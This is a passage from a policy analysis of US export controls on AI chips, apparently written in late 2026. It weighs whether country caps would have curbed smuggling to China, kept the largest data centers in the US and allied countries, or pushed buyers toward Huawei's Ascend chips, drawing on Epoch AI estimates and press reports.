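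China gets less from a rented chip than from a smuggled one, because the operator can cut off the customer and officials can pressure the operator. Renting is therefore a better reason for a rule about customers than for a cap. The November 2026 rule focused on customers.

### Whether smuggling moves to unlisted countries

The November 2026 list tests the argument that smugglers move to another country whenever the United States restricts one. BIS did not publish country-by-country evidence for choosing Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

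Public evidence supports four of the five to varying degrees. Malaysia has the gap in its trade figures, and Megaspeed is based in Singapore. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plot to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials searching a Megaspeed subsidiary found server racks without their chips. None of the major smuggling cases made public so far centers on Brazil, though officials may have had secret intelligence about it or expected smugglers to go there next.

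Some smuggling already appears to go through countries outside the five. The Washington nonprofit C4ADS (2026) examined trade records from 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Exports of these chips to India still need no license, so smugglers can get them into the country without one. Vietnam is in country group D:1, for which BIS has required licenses since late 2023. Chips that passed through Vietnam after that are evidence of poor enforcement rather than of smugglers seeking out unrestricted countries. The 50 shipments were worth only about $13.4 million altogether, an average of $268,000, so they are weak evidence of where somebody would take an order for thousands of servers.

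The Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia is a small example of how firms can respond to tighter rules. When Singapore began to look more closely at AI exports, the Malaysian data center asked the company to replace its Singaporean subsidiary with one registered in Malaysia, which required only new paperwork. Moving a smuggling business takes more, such as a freight company, a warehouse and local partners, but these are not especially scarce in a large trading country.

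It will take months to learn whether the new list has shifted the trade. A researcher could repeat the Malaysian comparison for India, the Philippines and other unlisted countries, and look for new gaps between the exports to China they report and the imports Chinese customs records.

### Weak enforcement of the existing rules

Sending these chips to China without a license was already illegal, and BIS says that selling them to Chinese subsidiaries without one was too. The United States might therefore have stopped much of the trade without caps by properly enforcing the rules it had. On this view, a government that could not keep chips out of China would have been no better at policing limits on 140 other countries.

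Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed support this explanation. When Megaspeed applied to become a customer about three years ago, it had no reported revenue and an apparent shell company had just taken it over. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told Congress that Nvidia's checks nonetheless "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). After Megaspeed refused Nvidia access to its Malaysian sites, Teter put it on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to, but Nvidia did not tell the US government. Asked about tracking chips after sale, Teter said they had no built-in tracking mechanism and compared them to laptops and Toyota trucks.

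The Commerce Department was also slow, taking a year to clarify the parent-company requirement and eighteen months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to* (2026). CNAS thought smuggling had grown so large, and its extent was so uncertain, partly because BIS had too little money for enforcement.

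A worldwide license requirement would have been a form of enforcement, because BIS would have reviewed large orders before the chips left the factory. Under the rules that applied to Malaysia until November 2026, BIS mostly had to investigate after the chips had shipped. But reviewing orders helps only if officials notice the problems. Megaspeed says BIS took part in six months of inspections of the company and found no violations. BIS might well have granted Megaspeed licenses, in which case only the cap would have limited how many chips the company could buy.

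CNAS proposed ways to give officials better information without limiting purchases. Exporters would notify BIS of every sale, reexport or change of ownership, and software on the chips would let owners prove the chips were outside China. Dummy servers would be much less useful if the real ones had to report their location. Until such checks exist, a cap is a crude substitute, because it limits smuggling by restricting honest buyers too.

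Some enforcement has improved without caps. Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. In October 2026, its officials intercepted servers that shippers had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment was worth less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion missing from Malaysia's records of its trade with China, so either smuggling had already fallen sharply or officials were still catching very little of it.

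## Would caps have kept the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied countries?

The United States abandoned the caps before companies had to comply with them, but the largest AI data centers stayed there. The five largest that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States, as are the five planned to be largest. The caps would have made more difference in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where a single site holds, or may soon hold, several times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed a whole middle-tier country.

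### Where the chips went

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from trade data that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

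Supporters of the rule had feared that the industry would move abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted each large cloud company with universal status to keep at least 75 percent of its compute in the top tier. Excluding China, the United States alone received 80 percent of compute. Even if the middle tier had received all the rest, with none going to Japan, Britain or other allies, its share would have been 20 percent, less than the 25 percent the rule allowed. Some companies may have exceeded that limit, but the industry as a whole stayed within it without being required to.

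Epoch AI can make such estimates because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory joins the finished silicon to its memory. Its researchers use customs records to track chips from Taiwan to the countries that import them, then add an estimate of Chinese production. They estimate total computing power as well as the number of chips. The difference matters most for China, which has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, because many of those chips are weak.

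Customs records are an imperfect guide to where AI chips end up. The categories are broad, so the $1.9 billion of computer systems that Tom's Hardware reported Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in one month of 2025 may not all have contained AI chips. Chips can also move to another country after the first import, as the mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese records suggests. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Based on the power use of the sites in Epoch AI's data, that would be roughly 1 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. If the trade figures missed all of them, including them would raise China's share by several percentage points.

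Timing is a bigger problem with using these shares to test the caps. Developers can take nearly two years to turn empty land into a working data center, so many of the chips that arrived in early 2026 went to sites that companies had chosen before May 2025, when they still expected the rule to apply. The Gulf states also needed licenses throughout. The figures show that the industry had not moved abroad by mid-2026, but they don't rule out a later move.

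### The largest sites, running and planned

The biggest AI data center in Epoch AI's latest ranking is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. It holds about 1.48 million H100-equivalents and can supply its computing equipment with 1,246 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is second by computing power, with just over a million H100-equivalents, followed by an Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 818,000. The other two sites in the top five belong to Meta and Microsoft.

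Plans for the next two years show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin first among planned sites, at about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The next four are also American, and more than 1,500 megawatts is planned for each. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which counts announced campuses that need more than 100 megawatts, found that North America accounted for 80 percent of the power proposed in 2025. That figure includes proposals from before the administration dropped the caps in May. It is still somewhat better evidence than the chip shares, because companies that announced plans later in the year knew they were free to build elsewhere.

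Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements. Where it knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the power each chip draws. Otherwise it often estimates power from the cooling equipment visible on the roof. It expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Revisions can be large, particularly in China. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, it cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 in early November. Epoch AI's tracker covered only about 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. The rest is probably mostly smaller sites, but it could also include a large one in a country that publishes few permits.

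The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. In September 2024 the largest site held about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the country cap that BIS was then drafting was half that amount. The same cap now equals about 3 percent of Colossus 2. BIS meant the rising limit for national validated end users to stay about twelve months behind the frontier, but even that limit would have fallen further behind. It would have allowed 270,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, less than the largest site held a year and a half earlier, in June 2025.

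### Which countries would have reached the cap

In a middle-tier country, a single large, modern data center could have used nearly the whole three-year cap. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, runs a 42-megawatt building in southern Norway with about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, or 50,773 H100-equivalents in the Epoch AI data that Globaia (2026) republished. A building in Melbourne with 18,400 newer Blackwell chips, GB300s, comes to 46,488. Neither building would have faced a cap, because Norway and Australia were in the top tier.

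Malaysia would have far exceeded the standard cap. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes one operating site in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, with an unknown chip owner and an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, almost twelve times the cap. Even if the true figure were 1.4 times smaller, it would be more than eight times the cap. Chips that arrived before 2025 would not have counted, but Epoch AI believes part of the site consists of B300s, which Nvidia had not released by then. To hold that much compute legally at the end of 2026, the site would have needed at least three national validated end users, or an American cloud company with enough compute elsewhere.

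Most middle-tier countries cannot have come close to their caps. The sites Epoch AI tracks held about 13.9 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. If that was 44 percent of the world total, the total was about 32 million, and the 18 percent outside the United States and China was about 5.7 million. That is less than the 7 million needed to fill the caps of all 140 or so middle-tier countries, and Japan, Britain and the other allies held a large part of it. Carnegie expected India to use up its allowance quickly, which would take only one or two buildings like CoreWeave's. A uniform cap would therefore have severely restricted only a few countries.

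### The Gulf agreements measured against the caps

The November 2025 authorization covered up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for two companies, one in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates. The number of H100s these equal depends on how the chips are compared. Epoch AI compares their speed on 8-bit numbers, which makes a Blackwell GB300 equal to about 2.5 H100s and 35,000 of them equal to 88,000. BIS used each chip's best score, which makes a GB300 equal to 3.8 H100s and 35,000 of them equal to 133,000. Under the BIS method, which was the one that applied in law, each country would have exceeded even the doubled cap of 100,000 if each company could buy all 35,000 chips. If the two companies had to share the chips equally, each country would have received the equivalent of about 66,000 H100s, above the standard cap but within the doubled one.

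The Emirati plans are much larger. OpenAI and its partners are building Stargate UAE near Abu Dhabi, the first foreign site in OpenAI's Stargate program of giant data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* mentions reports that the Emirati company G42, Oracle or both may acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year. If these were GB300s, they would equal about 253,000 H100s by Epoch AI's method, enough to fill the standard cap five times every year. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of the campus to hold the same amount of computing power. It projects that the campus will reach one gigawatt in early 2028, when it would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents.

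| Purchase or site | H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's method) | Standard caps of 50,000 | Doubled caps of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's building in Norway | 51,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 35,000 GB300s, the November 2025 authorization | 88,000 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 GB300s, or the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE | 253,000 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Stargate UAE at one gigawatt | 2,021,000 | 40.4 | 20.2 |

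A quota counted in chips allows more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI's figures for a planned site in Iowa imply that a chip from Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has the computing power of nearly nine H100s. One year's quota of Blackwell chips and two years' quota of Rubin chips would therefore supply almost exactly the 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for the campus. BIS's caps counted computing power instead of chips, so they would not have grown as chips improved.

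G42 could have applied for national validated status, which had a limit separate from the country cap. That limit was the equivalent of 270,000 H100s at the end of 2026. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would have fit under it by Epoch AI's method, but not by BIS's, which counts 100,000 GB300s as about 380,000 H100s. The full gigawatt would have required at least seven validated companies at the 2027 limit. The AI Diffusion Rule might therefore have permitted a smaller first phase, but one company could not have built the whole campus as planned.

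### What an American cloud company could have built abroad

A cloud company with universal status and a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 each in India, Brazil and Malaysia, the most the 7 percent limit allowed per country, and the remaining 40,000 of its middle-tier allowance in Poland. At the density Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi, 70,000 H100-equivalents need about 55 megawatts, so the company could have built a data center slightly larger than CoreWeave's Norwegian building in each of the first three countries.

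An American company would have needed about 3.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide to own the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE under the 7 percent limit. It would have needed nearly 29 million to own the full gigawatt, which is close to the estimated world total in September 2026, so this limit alone would have kept any one American company from owning a campus of that size in the middle tier.

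However, the limits applied to each company separately, so several companies could have built in the same country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they still had that share of a world total of 32 million H100-equivalents, and all five had universal status, together they could have put about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in Malaysia and 5.6 million in the middle tier as a whole. The BIS limits would have kept the largest clusters out of the middle tier, but one country could still have acquired more than thirty times its cap.

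### What the security conditions could protect against

BIS's conditions for validated data centers included windowless server rooms, staff screening and secure storage of model weights. These could address only some of the risks of a foreign site, because a government can act against a building on its territory in ways that no company can prevent. Carnegie opposed keeping all chips in the United States, but it listed cyber espionage and the physical seizure of American-owned data centers among the dangers of putting them abroad.

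Location matters least for theft over a network, since a hacker can attack a server in Ohio as well as one in Abu Dhabi. It matters more for spying by the host country, whose security service can recruit employees or demand entry to the building. The required screening was for past work for embargoed governments, so it would not have excluded a former officer of the host country's own intelligence service.

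A windowless room offers no protection against seizure. A government that took over a data center would gradually lose some of the benefit, because it would need replacement parts and software updates from American companies. But if soldiers reached a running system before the owner could erase the weights, the government might keep a working copy of the model. Keeping the largest training clusters in Texas would not prevent this, because running a model at a site abroad generally means storing its weights there.

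A host government can also apply pressure without seizing anything, by threatening a site's electricity or permits. This risk is the best argument for the 7 percent limit, which Carnegie thought did little for security. A company under that limit could lose all its data centers in one middle-tier country and still have at least 93 percent of its compute. Without the limit, it could have put a quarter of its chips in the UAE, which would have given the Emirati government much more leverage in any dispute.

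The war in Iran made military attack a practical concern for the Gulf in 2026. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, but could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. In its entry *Stargate UAE*, the industry directory Data Center Map withholds the campus's address from the public because of the situation in the Middle East. This can't hide much, because the campus will draw a gigawatt and is large enough that Epoch AI has published a satellite image of it. None of the rule's published security conditions would protect a building from a missile. Spreading chips among several countries would at least limit the loss, and the 7 percent limit would have forced large companies to do so.

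When the administration stopped enforcing the caps, it also gave up the main incentive for operators to accept these conditions. Until November 2026, most operators in Johor could buy chips without an American license, so they didn't have to satisfy BIS's requirements for windows, staff or cybersecurity. The American government could still write security terms into each license for the Gulf.

### The case for building abroad

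American companies have practical reasons to want data centers abroad. Carnegie pointed out that some countries require companies to keep certain data within their borders, and that distance delays a model's responses. A bank in São Paulo may therefore need a data center in Brazil, even if Texas has enough power for one. Construction can also be cheaper abroad. In Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*, an executive who sells cooling products said that lower building costs were one reason for new projects in the region around Johor.

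Building data centers in the United States has become harder in some places. Epoch AI noted in a review of the American Stargate sites that Lordstown, Ohio, had banned future data centers, that residents opposed a site in Michigan, and that OpenAI had pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Uptime Intelligence found that the largest proposed campuses plan to generate their own power off the grid, which suggests that developers do not expect utilities to supply them quickly enough.

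Whether foreign sites add to American computing power depends on what is in short supply. If companies have chips but lack the electricity to run them, a site in Malaysia lets them use chips that would otherwise sit in a warehouse. But if chips are scarce, each one sent to Malaysia is one fewer in the United States. CNAS (2026) concluded in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, and that suppliers would need years to add capacity. This weakens the argument from scarce power, which was stronger when Carnegie made it in 2025. It also supports Anthropic's expectation that chips refused to foreign buyers would be used at home. Both shortages can exist at once, though, and a company may lack power in one region and chips in another.

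### Location, ownership and use

Many critics of the caps thought it mattered more who owned the chips than where they were, since an American company in Seattle can remotely shut off a customer in Johor. The exemption for American-owned companies in the November 2026 rule reflects the same view.

Stargate UAE is hard to classify on this view. The site is Emirati, the chips probably belong to G42, and the user is OpenAI. If Oracle owned the same chips, the campus would count as American by ownership, but the Emirati government would have the same power to enter it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between activities that a country's companies control and those that take place on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain the report maps, but only one of the nine is in Switzerland. The report concludes that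 neither kind of link "alone establishes government control".

Ownership is probably a better guide than location to smuggling and to who can rent the chips, but location matters more for seizure, attack and pressure from the host country. A policy based on ownership also requires officials to know who the owner is, and in Malaysia they often don't. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying Nvidia's chips, and asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at the largest known site in Johor.

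National shares of chips also do not show who uses them. Around Johor, Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent operate alongside American ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the computing power that Chinese companies rent as well as what they own, and estimated that China had access to about an eighth of the world total. Epoch AI's trade data put China's share at about a tenth. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap between them does not measure how much China rents abroad. Epoch AI's data on chip owners do not show that amount either, because they do not record where each company keeps its chips.

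### How much of the Gulf build-out exists

According to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*, the partners announced in 2025 that Stargate UAE would open with 200 megawatts in 2026, grow to one gigawatt, and eventually form part of a five-gigawatt campus. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in operation. It expected the first two buildings to open in December, but its latest satellite image was a year old and showed two partly built buildings, with no clear sign of work on others. Confirmed construction was therefore about 4 percent of the five gigawatts announced.

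The Saudi and Emirati authorizations also only permit purchases, and do not show how many chips have arrived. If Stargate UAE reaches one gigawatt in January 2028, it will have only about 4 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI projects for all the sites it tracks. Nearly four-fifths of that projected computing power was not yet operating in September 2026, when the sites held 13.9 million H100-equivalents. They would hold 64 million by early 2029 if developers completed everything on schedule. Epoch AI includes a planned site only when construction has begun and completion seems reasonably likely, but plans can still change after that, as they did when OpenAI withdrew from the Abilene expansion.

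## Do limits on American chips push countries toward Chinese hardware?

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule warned that countries denied American chips would buy Chinese ones instead, a shift known as backfill. For that to happen, a country has to want more chips than the United States lets it buy, a Chinese supplier has to have chips to spare, and the buyer has to be able to run its software on them without losing too much time or performance. In the first two years the rule's caps were meant to cover, supply was the main obstacle. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could not meet demand at home, and by late August 2026 it had not completed any known sale of them abroad.

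### Who would have wanted more than the cap

Most middle-tier countries would have stayed well below their caps and had no reason to look for another supplier. The exceptions, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, wanted a great deal of computing power. The largest known site in Johor holds an estimated 534,000 H100-equivalents more than Malaysia's standard cap. Replacing that excess with Huawei chips would have taken about 60 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

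A capped country also had alternatives to Huawei. It could negotiate to double its cap, rent computing power abroad, or attract validated operators. Validated operators had to avoid depending on Chinese chips, so one in Johor that filled a few data halls with Chinese chips might have lost its access to American ones.

### How many chips Huawei can make

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He expected "most or all" of them to go to companies in China, according to Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). He also warned that China was "catching up quickly", as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported.

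Later estimates were much higher. That September, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projected about four times the official figure, according to The Decoder. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on Huawei's own plans for one model, the 910C. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, used a middle estimate and a deliberately aggressive one. Epoch AI's latest estimate for 2025 matches the aggressive one.

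| Estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 at most | None given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | None given |
| Huawei's plans, from IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 (910C only) | About 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

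The estimates differ partly because people count different things. A 910C contains two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so a figure for dies can be twice the figure for finished chips. Kessler may also have counted only chips whose dies came from Chinese factories. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, which McGuire says was illegal, and Huawei was still using up that stock in 2025.

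Huawei's share of computing power is much smaller than its share of chips because its Ascend chips are relatively weak. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia in the same year. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Even if China exported every chip, Epoch AI's higher figure would fill only about 18 standard country caps.

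Low yields and slow production limit Huawei's output. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and gets far fewer working dies from each silicon wafer than TSMC does with a similar process. SMIC and its partners also take about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

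The other limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips made that year have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

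Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). It recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent, citing tight supplies of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia, half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

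### What Huawei has offered abroad

Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell AI chips abroad without completing a deal, according to Stan (2026) in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. The known offers are small.

| Place | Date | What Huawei offered or discussed | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states and Southeast Asia | 2025 | A couple of thousand chips of its second-best model | No completed sale |
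| South Korea | 2025 | Promotion of the 950 series at an event | No known sale |
| Latin America | June 2026 | Ascend chips for its cloud business, under consideration | No known deployment |
| Egypt | August 2026 | 2,008 chips, mostly from the 950 series | No confirmed delivery |
| Malaysia | September 2026 | 910Cs, number unknown | No decision by 8 September |

In 2025 Huawei offered foreign buyers its second-best chip because it was making too few 910Cs. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported that the head of Huawei's cloud business in the region said only that the company was considering deploying Ascend AI chips there.

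Egypt is the best-documented case. Huawei proposed 1,408 chips for training models and 600 for running them, and said it could build the data centers in 12 months. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so the proposal comes to about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single buyer could have imported 1,700 a year without a license, so the caps would not have stopped Egypt from ordering the same computing power from Nvidia. The older controls are more likely to have made buying from Nvidia harder, because Egypt is in country group D:4 and its buyers have needed licenses since 2023.

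Washington responded to Huawei's bid by trying to assemble a rival one from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Egypt and China agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI when President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September, but that Washington got the big technology deal. A government can thus benefit from a Huawei offer without accepting it, and a country at its cap could have used one to bargain for a higher limit.

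Malaysia might be a more important customer. It was leaning toward Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Wang (2026) identified the model as the Ascend 910C in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. If it chose them, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have picked Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026) in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*.

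But in September 2026 a Malaysian government project needed no American license for Nvidia chips and faced no cap on them. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had said that Malaysia did not want merely to consume technology developed elsewhere. A government that wants a second supplier may buy from Huawei no matter how many American chips it can get. Still, the press had reported in August that new American controls were coming, so Malaysia may have been preparing for them. Governments might also have learned from the AI Diffusion Rule that Washington could ration chips at short notice. If so, the rule encouraged them to look elsewhere even though it never took effect.

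The Gulf states provide some evidence that limits don't push countries toward Chinese hardware. Buyers there needed American licenses and could afford Huawei's chips, but they mostly kept pressing Washington for Nvidia's, and the UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment to get them. However, they had reason to expect that they would eventually get licenses, and a country facing a fixed cap might not.

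Chinese cloud companies could also have supplied computing power from their own data centers. In early 2025 Rhodium Group found that Huawei was building data centers abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware for AI. That December, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

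### The cost of leaving CUDA

CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, includes ready-made routines for the calculations that AI models repeat constantly. Most developers write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls these routines for them. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, and in principle a developer can keep the same program and have the framework call CANN instead. But if the program needs a routine that CANN lacks or runs slowly, engineers have to write a replacement, change how the program divides its work among chips, and check that the model still gives the right results.

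Even very good engineers can fail to overcome this. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei staff, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers also found that the 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance, although its rated processing power is about 80 percent of the H100's. A buyer who relied on the specifications would have overestimated the chip by about a third. Some of that shortfall may come from the hardware, since memory and connections between chips also affect performance.

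Switching to Chinese chips is easier for a buyer that only runs finished models. Its engineers have to get one model working well on the new chips, and can then use it for months, while a developer training new models keeps changing its code. Chinese companies already train mostly on Nvidia chips and run more of their models on Chinese ones.

Huawei is also closer to Nvidia on the hardware that matters for running models. The speed of generating an answer often depends less on how fast a chip calculates than on how fast it reads the model from memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth, so the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar. The Huawei price is a guess, though, and if it were 60 percent higher, the B300 would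 offer more bandwidth per dollar too.

This is a problem for the caps because BIS had the least reason to restrict banks and hospitals, which mainly want to run models, yet they could have moved to Huawei more easily than a company training frontier models. But a country that had used up its cap would still own tens of thousands of American chips, so its engineers would have had the extra work of maintaining software for both kinds, unless they used the Huawei chips for separate tasks.

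CANN may improve as more people use it. Epoch AI says Nvidia's demanding customers find bottlenecks that its engineers then fix in the software and the next chip. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and export controls give them a strong reason to. Epoch AI thinks this process has only begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

### What smuggling suggests about spare capacity

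Chinese companies pay up to twice the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips, so China seems unlikely to have many chips to export. ChinaTalk's breakdown of the computing power available to Chinese companies supports this.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% |
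| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

Chinese companies were therefore getting about two-thirds of their computing power from foreign chips. The amount they rented is very uncertain (600,000 to 1.8 million), but even at the low end, foreign chips would have supplied well over half.

This is good evidence that China could not have supplied Malaysia or the UAE on a large scale. Using high-end assumptions about Chinese production, McGuire calculated that the 35,000 GB300s the United States planned to sell to the UAE had half the processing power of all the chips Huawei was making that year.

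The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is weaker evidence against small exports of Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's chips are better for training, so China could import them while selling Ascends abroad. Huawei's bid in Egypt would have used about 0.1 percent of the company's 2026 output. The Chinese government backs a campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and might accept a slightly worse shortage at home to win a foreign customer. A few thousand chips would give Huawei a working site to show other buyers, although they would replace little of the computing power withheld by a cap on American chips.

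### Whether lasting caps would have helped Huawei grow

Critics who cite backfill as an argument against caps can accept that Huawei had few chips to spare in 2025 and still share Heim's worry that officials would treat the shortage as permanent. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if Chinese companies greatly expand their memory factories and devote 30 percent of that capacity to HBM. Those assumptions are optimistic, and the output would still be only about 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. But the standard caps for all the middle-tier countries totaled only about 7 million H100-equivalents, so at that level of production Huawei could compete seriously there even if it kept most of its chips in China.

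The caps would have sped up this growth only if Huawei lacked customers, and for now it has more than it can supply. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market to reach 646 billion yuan by 2030. SMIC would not get better machines, and no more HBM would be made, because of an order from Brazil. Foreign demand would matter more once those shortages eased, because Huawei could then build factories knowing that capped countries would buy whatever China did not. Foreign users would also help improve Huawei's CANN software.

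BIS had set the country caps only through 2027, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to have many more chips until after that. Officials could have raised the caps as Chinese output grew, but they would have needed good estimates of that output, and the official figure for 2025 was apparently only a quarter of the true one.

### Chinese models on American chips

A country can use Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a company in Kenya can download one and run it on Nvidia hardware. Rhodium noted that American cloud companies began offering DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Customers' data then passes through the American company's servers rather than DeepSeek's, which avoids the main privacy concern that led Italy, South Korea, Australia and others to restrict DeepSeek's app.

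Many of DeepSeek's foreign users depend on American hardware, so it is a mistake to count them as evidence of backfill, in which Chinese chips replace American ones. Caps on American chips would have reduced the computing power available for running any model, Chinese or American, but would not have prevented people abroad from using DeepSeek. A tight cap might even have made Chinese models more attractive if they needed fewer chips to do the same work.

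The two markets could become more closely linked. The Straits Times has reported that DeepSeek released a model tailored to Huawei's chips. If Chinese developers write the best versions of their models for CANN, a country that already relies on those models will find Ascend chips easier to adopt. Huawei's supervisory board chairman, Guo Ping, told new employees in September 2026 that he wanted Ascend chips to run every AI model, including those from outside China.

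### Selling chips to China to keep it dependent

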